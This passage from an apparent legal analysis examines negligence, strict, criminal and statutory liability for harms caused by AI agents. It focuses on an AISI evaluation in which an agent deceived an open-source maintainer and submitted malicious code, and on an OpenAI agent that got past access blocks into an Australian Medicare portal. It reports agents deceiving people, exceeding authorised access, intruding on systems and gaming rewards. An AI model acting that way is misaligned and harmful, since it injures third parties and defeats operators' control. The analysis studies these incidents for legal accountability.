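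The statement concludes that existing law can deal with most AI harms without a special liability regime. It does not bind any court, but judges may well follow it, since courts have widely cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that advised on this statement, so he is not a detached judge of its quality.

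Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that negligence often decides who bears the loss when the parties have no contract, and that its usual requirements are easy to apply in many cases. But according to New Law Journal's *Common law solutions to AI problems*, the Taskforce found the law uncertain on whether product liability covers standalone software, and on what happens when AI causes harm but nobody can prove negligence. Both uncertainties would matter to someone injured by an agent under training, because the developer may never have sold a product and may hold all the evidence.

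### Negligence by a public body

The government sometimes defeats negligence claims because public bodies generally have no duty to protect people from harm that others cause, but that rule would not protect AISI. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers knocked over an elderly passer-by while arresting a suspected drug dealer. The Supreme Court held that the ordinary law of negligence applied because the officers' own actions had injured her. AISI likewise created the danger by running the agents and connecting them to the internet.

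Breach would be more closely contested, and AISI's public purpose would help its case. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a fireman was hurt when heavy equipment slipped on a lorry that was not built to carry it. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because the crew was hurrying to free a woman trapped under a vehicle, which justified the risk. The Compensation Act 2006 similarly lets a court consider whether a precaution would stop people from doing a desirable activity. AISI could argue that the public needs to know what these models can do, and that a test without internet access would underestimate what a determined attacker could do with them.

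That defence is unconvincing because AISI had an option between open access and no test at all. It said in its own report that it needed internet access so that agents could download tools, and that it already used finely tuned network controls in all its other evaluations. Letting agents download from a list of permitted sites, but not create accounts or send messages, would have kept most of the benefit. AISI also said that it had once judged the risk acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and it had misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to treat success within the rules as impossible when it was not.

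The dates also weaken AISI's defence. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a contaminated anaesthetic paralysed two patients, and the hospital was not negligent because nobody then knew that the glass containers could develop invisible cracks. AISI could have made the same argument about a test run in the spring. However, OpenAI announced on 21 July that agents in a hacking test had attacked Hugging Face, and the behaviour AISI reported began on 25 July. AISI might fairly say that four days is little time to redesign a test, but a claimant would answer that AISI could have postponed it.

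AISI has since set a higher standard for itself and, in practice, for other evaluators. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It has also shown that a safer method exists. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI used one AI system to simulate the whole outside world for another, so that no attack could reach a real person. Simulation is an imperfect substitute, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some comparisons for this reason.

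Causation can be hard to prove when AI is involved, and Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce saw possible "liability gaps" where autonomous systems make decisions. Causation is easier to prove in this incident than in most, because AISI kept transcripts and its researchers could replay the crucial moment with simulated responses.

Järviniemi and colleagues started those replays when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They added up to sixteen pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all sixteen, the model still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 attempts.

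A claimant who complains only that AISI failed to tell the agent who was real would therefore probably lose on causation. A complaint that AISI failed to forbid the attack is much stronger, since the agent stopped short of attacking in 22 of 25 attempts after a clear prohibition. This result is only a guide, because the researchers put the prohibition in a summary, whereas an evaluator would normally put it in the original instructions, which an agent might forget or reinterpret over a long run. Blocking access to GitHub would have prevented the attack whatever the agent had read.

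The Taskforce also considers *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), as Whittaker notes. In that case, workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not determine whose fibres were responsible. The House of Lords allowed the workers to claim against any employer that had materially increased the risk. The exception is narrow, and courts have been reluctant to extend it. It might help a victim if agents from several developers attacked the same server at once, but AISI's records show which agent did what.

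### What the maintainer lost

A negligence claim needs a loss that the law recognises, even when the case on breach and causation is good. The maintainer spent time examining bad code and arguing with people who did not exist. English courts generally treat wasted time as pure economic loss, and they do not compensate distress in negligence unless it amounts to a psychiatric illness.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that trespass to goods may fill some of the gaps. It cites *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), in which the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. The infection was deliberate, and the blog found no decision on an unintentional intrusion into someone's data. The maintainer would face a further problem, because the project sat on GitHub's servers and the agent never touched the maintainer's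 own machine. The person who opened the malicious file ran it on their own machine, but chose to do so in an environment built for that purpose.

Data protection law might offer more. The agent collected personal data about the maintainers when it researched them. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, a person can claim compensation for distress alone, and an organisation that took part in unlawful processing must prove that it was not in any way responsible for the harm. AISI would argue that it never decided to collect this data and so was not the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process it. The maintainer would answer that AISI chose the agent, its task and its access. Because AISI is established in Britain, this law could protect a maintainer who lives abroad.

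Any award would be small. If the maintainer spent ten hours on the episode and a court valued each hour at £50 (an invented figure), the loss would be £500. England has a simplified procedure for most claims of up to £10,000, in which the loser usually doesn't pay the winner's lawyers. A maintainer could sue the government over £500 without risking much more than the court fees, though the legal questions are new enough that a judge might move the case to a more expensive procedure.

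The result would be different if the maintainer had accepted the code. Everyone who installed the project might then have run it, and some could have lost files or had to shut down systems. Those users would have much larger claims, and AISI might try to blame the maintainer for approving the change. That would probably fail, because the agent set out to deceive the maintainer, and a person deceived by a string of false identities is not obviously careless.

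### The rogue employee and the rogue agent

An employer can be vicariously liable without being at fault, so a claimant would like to treat the agent as AISI's employee. HSF Kramer says this could avoid the question of whether any human knew what the agent was doing, but calls the point untested. But according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce's statement treats vicarious liability as unavailable for the acts of AI itself, because an AI system has no legal personality.

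*WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) is the leading modern case on an employee who turns against his employer. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. When his managers asked him to send payroll data to the company's external auditors, he secretly kept a copy and later published the details of nearly 100,000 employees online. Thousands of those employees sued Morrisons. Two lower courts held the company vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that it was not.

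The court asked whether the wrong was so closely connected with what Skelton was authorised to do that it could fairly count as done in the ordinary course of his employment. Giving him the data, and so the opportunity to publish it, was not enough to make Morrisons liable. Publishing the data was not part of his job, and he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

The Morrisons employee misused his access to pursue a private grudge, whereas Mythos 5, according to AISI, misused its access to complete the task it had been set. That difference makes Morrisons a poor defence for a company in AISI's position. *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862) is much closer. A bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival, although his employer had told its drivers not to do this. The employer was liable because the driver was doing his job, however badly. If Mythos 5 had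 been a human tester, AISI would probably have been liable for the tester's conduct even if it had expressly forbidden the attack.

An English court could treat software as analogous to an employee, as scholars have proposed in Germany. But that would make every business that uses an AI system strictly liable for the system's mistakes, with no clear account of what counts as a mistake by software. The Taskforce evidently saw no need for the analogy.

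A claimant can also use vicarious liability in a more ordinary way, because the researchers who set up the test are people and can be negligent. If they were, the Crown is liable as their employer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement also contains more than the draft on duties that a defendant cannot delegate. An organisation under such a duty is liable even when it entrusts the work to a competent contractor. Courts mostly impose these duties towards people already in the defendant's care, such as pupils and patients, so a stranger on GitHub would struggle to rely on one.

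### Keeping something dangerous: Rylands v Fletcher

Some lawyers look further back, to Rylands v Fletcher. John Rylands had a reservoir built for his cotton mill in Lancashire. Nobody realised that old shafts beneath it connected with a coal mine, and in 1860 the water broke through and flooded the mine. The mine's owner, Fletcher, won in the House of Lords in 1868, although Rylands himself had not been careless. In the court below, the judge Colin Blackburn had said broadly that someone who brings onto his land a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril, and is answerable for the natural consequences if it gets out.

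According to UK Human Rights Blog, an AI agent that can conspire with others fits that description. The analogy is appealing because a developer collects something powerful for its own purposes, knows that it would be dangerous if it escaped, and is the only party able to contain it. Strict liability would also spare victims from proving what went wrong inside a system that even its makers do not fully understand.

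Judges have since narrowed the rule a great deal, and AISI's case would fail at several points.

The first is the requirement of an escape. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured a government inspector. The House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing had left the premises. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire spread from a store of tyres, and the Court of Appeal held that the rule did not apply because the fire, not the tyres, had escaped. AISI's agents stayed on its own machines, and AISI stresses that none broke out of the sandbox. They sent messages and code through a connection that AISI had deliberately opened. Even if the malicious code counts as a dangerous thing that escaped, AISI never collected or kept it, because the agent wrote it during the run.

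The rule also protects only interests in land. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Transco v Stockport* (2003), where water from a council's pipe had washed away an embankment and left a gas main exposed. The court treated the rule as a branch of private nuisance, the tort of interfering with somebody's use of their land. The rule therefore would not cover harm to a software project, nor would it compensate financial loss unconnected with land, the kind of loss an AI agent is most likely to cause.

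In *Transco*, the claim failed because piping water to a block of flats is an ordinary use of land. The rule now covers only activities that are exceptionally dangerous and out of the ordinary. The claimant here has a better argument, because few organisations connect a skilled hacking agent to the internet with its safeguards off. AISI describes this as common practice among evaluators, but that does not make it ordinary for everyone else. Under *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the defendant must also have been able to foresee the relevant type of damage, though not how the escape would happen. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, an attack on an outsider's systems was foreseeable.

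A court could in theory reshape the rule for AI. UK Human Rights Blog calls this unlikely, mainly because negligence can deal with most of the reported incidents. That slightly overstates how much negligence helps victims whose losses are purely financial. But the House of Lords gave courts another reason for caution in *Cambridge Water*, where it said that Parliament should create any strict liability for especially hazardous activities, since Parliament can specify exactly which activities are covered.

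### Suing the Crown or the developer

Until 1947, a person generally could not sue the Crown in tort. The Crown Proceedings Act of that year made the Crown liable for torts by its servants and agents, much as if it were a private employer. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Järviniemi and colleagues' page on AISI's website, so a claimant would normally sue the department. The court could award damages but could not grant an injunction against the Crown. Instead, it could declare what the law required and expect the government to comply.

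A claimant from any country could bring that case in England. The judge might have to apply foreign law, because English courts usually decide a tort claim under the law of the place where the damage occurred. AISI has not said where the maintainer lives.

An American maintainer would find it much harder to sue the British government in American courts. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act gives foreign states immunity there unless an exception applies. One exception covers torts that cause injury or damage to property in the United States. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man living in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls. A federal appeals court dismissed his claim because the whole tort had to take place in the United States, and part of it had happened abroad. A claim over AISI's test would face the same problem. The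 exception also excludes claims that arise from deceit, and much of what the agent did was deceptive.

The maintainer could try the exception for commercial activity instead. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court said that this exception depends on the nature of what a state does, not its purpose. Irregular tests AI models as a business, so AISI was arguably doing something commercial even though its purpose was public safety. That argument is reasonable, but the activity must also have a direct effect in the United States, and code that the maintainer rejected had very little effect there.

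Anthropic has no immunity and is based in San Francisco, so an American claimant could sue it in California. An English claimant could ask an English court for permission to sue it in England, but would have to show that the damage or an important part of the wrongful conduct happened there.

The Taskforce's statement could help either side in such a case. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, summarises one passage as saying that developers are more likely to be liable for what a system does the more it can do without human input. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not have foreseen. Mythos 5 acted with very little human input, so the result would depend on what Anthropic could have foreseen.

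Anthropic's own investigation is a problem for the company because it had found by 24 July that Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had broken into outside organisations. AISI's agents began targeting real people the next day. A claimant would want to know whether anyone at Anthropic warned AISI in time, and if not, why.

Anthropic would answer that AISI was an expert customer. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which concerned a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, founded the modern law of negligence. The manufacturer owed the drinker a duty partly because nobody was likely to examine the bottle before it reached her. Anthropic, however, gave Mythos 5 to AISI, whose job was to examine it. AISI also decided to open the internet connection, wrote the instructions and chose how to monitor the runs. This defence is strong if AISI knew as much about the model's behaviour as Anthropic did, but weaker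 if Anthropic had learned something on 24 July and did not tell AISI.

If Anthropic and AISI were both at fault, California's rule of joint liability and the Crown's immunity could together leave Anthropic paying AISI's share. Anthropic could recover that share in the United States only by overcoming the same immunity that blocked the maintainer's claim against the Crown. It could instead seek a contribution in England, or rely on its agreement with AISI if that says who pays. A company lending an unfiltered model to a foreign government would be wise to agree in writing beforehand who pays for any harm.

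## The Australian Medicare portal: corporate criminal fault

An English prosecutor could convict someone over AISI's test only if a researcher knew what the agents were doing. In a case against a company under Australian federal law, prosecutors can also use the company's culture to establish the intention or knowledge that an offence requires. That rule could matter to OpenAI because in June 2026 one of its agents got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

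OpenAI has described the activity as "internal training and evaluation" without saying which. No claim, charge, fine or settlement over the incident had become public by December 2026.

### A search for spending figures

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in California), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated figures. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the agent got past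 repeated access blocks.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the company's public statement mentioned only statistics and file names, whereas Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files. In its message to Services Australia, OpenAI confirmed that the model had written at least one.

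OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Neither that description nor the request to research medical spending establishes whether the incident occurred during evaluation or training.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Albanese made the incident public in a speech to the United Nations on 24 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

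### Whether the data were "restricted"

Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), named the most obvious charge, which is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. Under section 478.1 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, the prosecution must prove that a person caused the access or modification, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

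Data are "restricted" only if an access control system on the computer limits who can reach them. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code had directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may simply have followed that direction. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

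OpenAI's email, whose text came out later, weakens that defence. An open address explains how the agent reached the reporting service, but not why the server then followed the agent's instructions and returned internal files. A prosecutor could argue that the settings which kept those files from ordinary visitors were an access control system. OpenAI could answer that a portal without a password did not control access, and that criminal courts should read unclear offences in the defendant's favour. The outcome would probably depend on whether the portal's blocks enforced a rule about who could see which files, which would make the data restricted, or merely rejected badly formed requests, which would not. Neither side had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote.

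The law firm Sparke Helmore had already suggested that section 477.2 might apply to autonomous AI. Jonathan Khoo admitted this offence after mining cryptocurrency on CSIRO's computers. The offence does not require the data to be restricted, and adding data counts as modifying it, so the test file might be enough. But one small file is weak evidence of the knowledge and recklessness that the offence requires.

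OpenAI's location in the United States is a smaller obstacle. The Code's computer offences cover conduct entirely abroad if the result occurs at least partly in Australia. A foreign defendant has a defence if the country where it acted has no corresponding offence, but the United States has the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Attorney-General, who is a politician, must consent to any prosecution of a foreign company over conduct wholly abroad. American courts do not generally enforce foreign criminal fines, so Australia would have to collect any fine from OpenAI's assets or income in Australia.

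### Intention across billions of runs

Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". A prosecutor must prove the state of mind of the person or company that deployed the agent. Hattie expected this to be very difficult when the agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

Proving who caused the access would be easier. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and somebody at OpenAI started the run. A company is also responsible for the physical acts of employees doing their jobs.

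A prosecutor could rely on the Code's definition of intention, under which a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A developer could run agents so many times that an intrusion becomes almost certain. Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found an intrusion in about one of every 23,501 runs. At that rate, a developer that started a million runs should expect about 43 intrusions, and staff who knew the rate could hardly deny knowing that some would happen.

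The argument probably fails for June 2026. Anthropic had not yet counted its intrusions, and hacking tests are much riskier than research on health spending. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI had worked out a similar rate. A court might also require awareness of access to these particular data, not just of intrusions in general. But the argument gets stronger with each review a developer completes. OpenAI has now examined billions of its own runs and presumably knows much better how often they go wrong.

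### Fault in a company's culture

Part 2.5 of the Code explains how a company can have a state of mind at all. Its rules have applied to federal offences generally since 2001. They attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by showing any of the following:

1. The board of directors engaged in the conduct or permitted the offence.
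2. A senior manager did so, unless the company proves that it took due care to prevent it.
3. A culture in the company directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach of the law.
4. The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

"Culture" here means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the company or in the part where the events took place. An American prosecutor usually has to find one employee with a guilty mind, but an Australian one could build a case around how OpenAI's training team worked.

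The words "led to" pose the greatest risk to OpenAI. If it used a scoring program that rewarded an agent for finding figures regardless of how the agent got them, that was a practice that may have led directly to the intrusion. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its training runs reinforced cheating, and in late May one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Information Age that calling the behaviour misaligned was "a bit disingenuous", because developers program these models to overcome obstacles.

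A prosecutor would have to be careful about dates. Casar criticised OpenAI for letting evaluations continue after security alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but both alerts came after the Medicare intrusion. They may be evidence of the culture in mid-June, though a court would give more weight to what OpenAI had tolerated before then. Casar also asked about reports that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He said he had found no confirmation or denial of this in any OpenAI document. If it happened before June with a manager's approval, it would be much better evidence.

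OpenAI would say that a reward is a software setting, not an attitude among its staff, and that its researchers study misbehaviour to reduce it. More fundamentally, it could argue that there was no offence for it to permit, because nobody is known to have intended this access. Read narrowly, the culture rules only transfer a guilty employee's state of mind to the employer. A broader reading is that they exist because a large organisation can break the law without any guilty employee, so the culture itself counts as the required intention.

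The wording favours the broad reading, since a company can be at fault just for failing to build a culture of compliance. But prosecutors have seldom relied on these rules, and a court might hesitate to read them broadly in a case about a few file names.

### What a conviction would achieve

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". He called OpenAI's cybersecurity woeful and said it could easily have stopped the intrusion, for example by disconnecting the computer from the internet. An agent that researches health spending needs the web, but OpenAI could have restricted it to reading approved sites.

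Walsh's complaint is really about carelessness, but section 478.1 requires intention and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. The Code's rules on criminal negligence would otherwise suit this case well, because they let a court judge a company's conduct as a whole by adding together what different employees did.

The fine would also be small, at most A$198,000 for one offence. Australian law converts a two-year maximum sentence into 120 penalty units for an individual and five times as many, or 600, for a company. Each unit was worth A$330 in June 2026. Walsh told the Guardian of AI companies that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable instead. Holding them liable would be harder still under present law, because the culture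 rules apply only to companies, and an executive is guilty only if they personally had the required state of mind.

A prosecution could still be worth bringing for other reasons. McKay argued that leaving the intrusion unchallenged would set a poor precedent, and a trial would force OpenAI to produce its logs. But an acquittal would also set a precedent, showing every developer that the existing offences do not cover an agent's unplanned intrusion.

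### Eighty-three days without notice

OpenAI told Services Australia about the intrusion 83 days after it happened, by Australian dates. The company seems not to have known about the intrusion for most of the first 54 days, but it knew for at least the last 29 days before it told the agency.

Australia's breach-notification laws did not cover this delay. Under the federal Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must report a breach likely to cause serious harm. New South Wales and Queensland have schemes that largely mirror the federal one, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Miralis, Dennis and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act, these duties fall on the organisation that held the data, not on the developer of the intruding agent. OpenAI also found no sign that the agent had reached personal information.

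A claim in negligence is possible in principle. People do not usually have to warn strangers of danger, but someone who created the danger may have to. The Australian Government's *AI and Australian law* lists negligence among the existing rules that apply to AI. The claimant must prove that the failure to warn promptly caused the harm. The agent's intrusion was over by August, so the most likely harm from the delay would be a criminal using the same flaw to break in. A prompt warning in August might have prevented such a break-in on 20 August, but would have come too late for one on 1 July. Nothing public suggests that either happened.

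OpenAI could also ask a court to reduce any damages for Services Australia's part of the delay. The agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The agency would reply that a company whose software has entered a government server should report it by telephone.

Services Australia's actual loss is mainly staff time, which is purely financial. Australian courts are somewhat more willing than Californian ones to compensate such losses. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied infected seed potatoes to a farm, and neighbouring growers lost the right to sell their crop in Western Australia. The High Court allowed the growers to recover, partly because the supplier could have identified who would suffer and the growers could do nothing to protect themselves. Services Australia could have protected itself by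 fixing the portal, so it would have trouble relying on the case.

The delay in reporting the intrusion was not a crime either. In *Miller*, the English case about the smouldering mattress, the defendant could still have put out the fire when he woke up. But OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, after it had ended, and that later knowledge cannot supply the intention OpenAI lacked in June. A prosecutor could use the delay as evidence of a culture that tolerated intrusions. OpenAI would answer that it was contacting dozens of affected organisations at the time, and that a company trying to hide an intrusion would not have reported it.

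### What the government decided

Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). A government taskforce was to consider police and parliamentary responses, and officials raised a possible referral to the Australian Federal Police. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force of its own, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI.

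By 10 November the government had apparently ruled out charges. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The government did not publish its reasons. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The police had announced no charges by December.

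Also on 10 November, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted all of them. It did not publish the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that breach security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. It does not intend to introduce the legislation until 2027, so none of this is binding yet.

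One recommendation is that the government consider making it compulsory to report agents' cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour" within a set time. That phrase is broad enough to cover the Medicare intrusion and probably the posts on the German wiki. Another is to protect developers who report promptly, with rules like the existing ones that restrict how officials may use what companies voluntarily tell them about cyber incidents.

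### An offence of failing to prevent harm

The most significant recommendation for liability is that officials explore a new criminal offence for a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

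Britain created an offence of this kind for bribery. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if an employee or anyone else working for it pays a bribe to win it business, even if the directors knew nothing. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, large organisations in Britain have faced a similar offence for fraud, with a defence of reasonable procedures. Australia adopted a version for foreign bribery in 2024, with a maximum fine of at least A$33 million. A similar penalty for AI harms would be a far greater threat than A$198,000.

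The bribery and fraud offences all require a person to have committed a crime. An AI agent cannot commit one, so simply copying the British approach would run into the problem that Hattie described. The Australian proposal avoids this problem by replacing the employee's crime with the AI model's harmful conduct. The prosecutor would need to prove only what the model did and what the company failed to do.

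The burden of proof may also differ. In Britain the company must show that its procedures were good enough. As worded, the Australian recommendation makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so the prosecution might have to prove that failure beyond reasonable doubt. This is fairer to the defendant, but it is hard for the prosecution when the company holds nearly all the records. Parliament could shift the burden to the company when it drafts the law.

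It is unclear whether the offence would have covered the Medicare intrusion, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident "relatively minor", and a law limited to serious harm would not cover it. A law that treated all unauthorised access as harmful would cover it, but also many trivial cases. To argue that OpenAI had not taken reasonable steps, a prosecutor could point to the missing safeguards and the eight weeks that passed before anyone recorded the incident. OpenAI could reply that in June 2026 few people expected a request for spending figures to end in a break-in, although its agents' conduct in May would make that harder to believe.

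The wording also covers only the company responsible for developing the model. An evaluator that left a test environment open to the internet, as Irregular did, might therefore escape charges. A developer could also face charges over a model that a customer had altered. A better draft would apply to whoever was running the agent and could contain it.

A new offence could also discourage the reporting that the other recommendations are meant to encourage. In 2018 an English jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, of failing to prevent bribery, even though it had reported the bribes itself. A developer that knows about that case may be less eager to search billions of old runs for crimes. Services Australia learned about its intrusion only because OpenAI had done such a search. Parliament could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports promptly. A complete exemption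 would go too far, because a developer could then skip the precautions and avoid punishment by reporting quickly.

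## California's bar on the autonomy defence and bills that go further

Australia's proposed offence would judge a developer by what its model did and what the company failed to prevent, regardless of intent. Some American legislators want civil law to work similarly. California has taken a small step with AB 316, which stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would go further and make developers pay for some harms even if they had been careful.

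### What AB 316 takes away

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to civil suits against a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Defendants can still raise other defences. The statute's final wording expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which resolves a concern of two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. They had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding that evidence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

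The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. Its only example of an attempt was Canadian. Air Canada told a tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02. Without the statute, a defendant could make this argument more convincingly about an agent that defied its instructions than about a chatbot that misstated a refund policy, so the statute may matter more for agents.

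A developer can still use evidence of an agent's autonomy to support other defences. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California. OpenAI could not argue that it was not responsible because the agents had chosen to attack. It could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected such an attack, or that JFrog or the people whose tokens had leaked were at fault. It probably could not ask a jury to assign a share of the fault to the agents, because software is not a person and calling it an entity would defeat the purpose of the statute. A judge would have to allow the argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agents chose to do, while rejecting the argument that OpenAI is not responsible because the agents chose to do it.

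### An agent that nobody released

AB 316 does not require the developer to have released the system. A company that trains an agent has developed it, and a firm that runs it in a test has used it, so the statute would apply to both Anthropic and Irregular if a victim sued them in California under state law. The law firm Baker Botts reads the wording as covering the entire AI supply chain. A cloud provider that only rents out the machines is a doubtful case, since it has arguably not used the agent.

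But the statute gives nobody a new right to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their claims. DseWiki's operator, for example, would still have to show that the agents' posts impaired its server. OpenAI could probably still argue that nobody intended those posts, because that argument denies an element of the claim rather than raising a defence.

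Alston & Bird note that the statute leaves federal criminal law unchanged. As a state rule about defences, it would not govern a civil claim under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act either. A victim outside California would have to persuade the court to apply Californian law, though that is a reasonable request when the developer trained and ran the agent there.

### Judging the agent as if it were human

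A bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly, *H 8052* (2026), would create a new claim against developers. A developer would be liable, however careful it had been, for injuries its system caused through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". Where a tort requires a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the system had it if a person acting the same way would have had it. The developer could try to rebut that presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mental states. The bill excludes only defamation.

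This would remove the obstacle that defeats most claims over the Hugging Face intrusion. A person who did what the agents did would have known that the access was unauthorised, so the court would presume that the agents knew. OpenAI would then have to pay for the resulting injuries even if none of its staff knew about the access.

The bill applies only if neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. The developer has a complete defence if it proves either that the system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job or that the injury resulted from a "capabilities failure". This means that the system did its job badly without doing anything that would be wrongful in a human. A coding agent missing an obscure bug would qualify, but a break-in would not.

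These defences could leave some victims worse off than they are now, because they also apply to "liability under the common law or existing statutes". A developer that tested its agent carelessly could defeat an ordinary negligence claim by showing that the agent behaved like a competent human. The Rhode Island General Assembly's earlier version, *H 5224* (2025), applied the defences only to strict liability, which was better for victims.

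New York Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a narrower bill on the same principle. The *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and only to injuries suffered by people who were not using the model. Its defences do not affect ordinary negligence claims. However, the injury must satisfy "the actual harm element of an ordinary negligence claim". A developer would argue that this excludes purely financial loss, the main loss in most of these incidents. The victim could answer that courts usually treat the economic loss rule as a limit on duty, and that the bill makes duty irrelevant. The victim's reading seems better, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence.

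No comparable bill is known to have come before California's legislature. One Californian proposal, SB 813, would instead have protected developers from liability. Under its June 2025 version, developers could have obtained a certificate from a private regulatory body and would then have been presumed not liable for harm their models caused, unless the claimant proved otherwise. In December 2026 the state's attorney general and a senator introduced a bill on "speed limits" for AI, but CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes its aims as slowing development and managing risk, not compensating victims.

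Some strict liability rules would do little for third parties. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Such a rule would not have helped Hugging Face, because it was not using OpenAI's test agents.

### Whether the bills cover models in training

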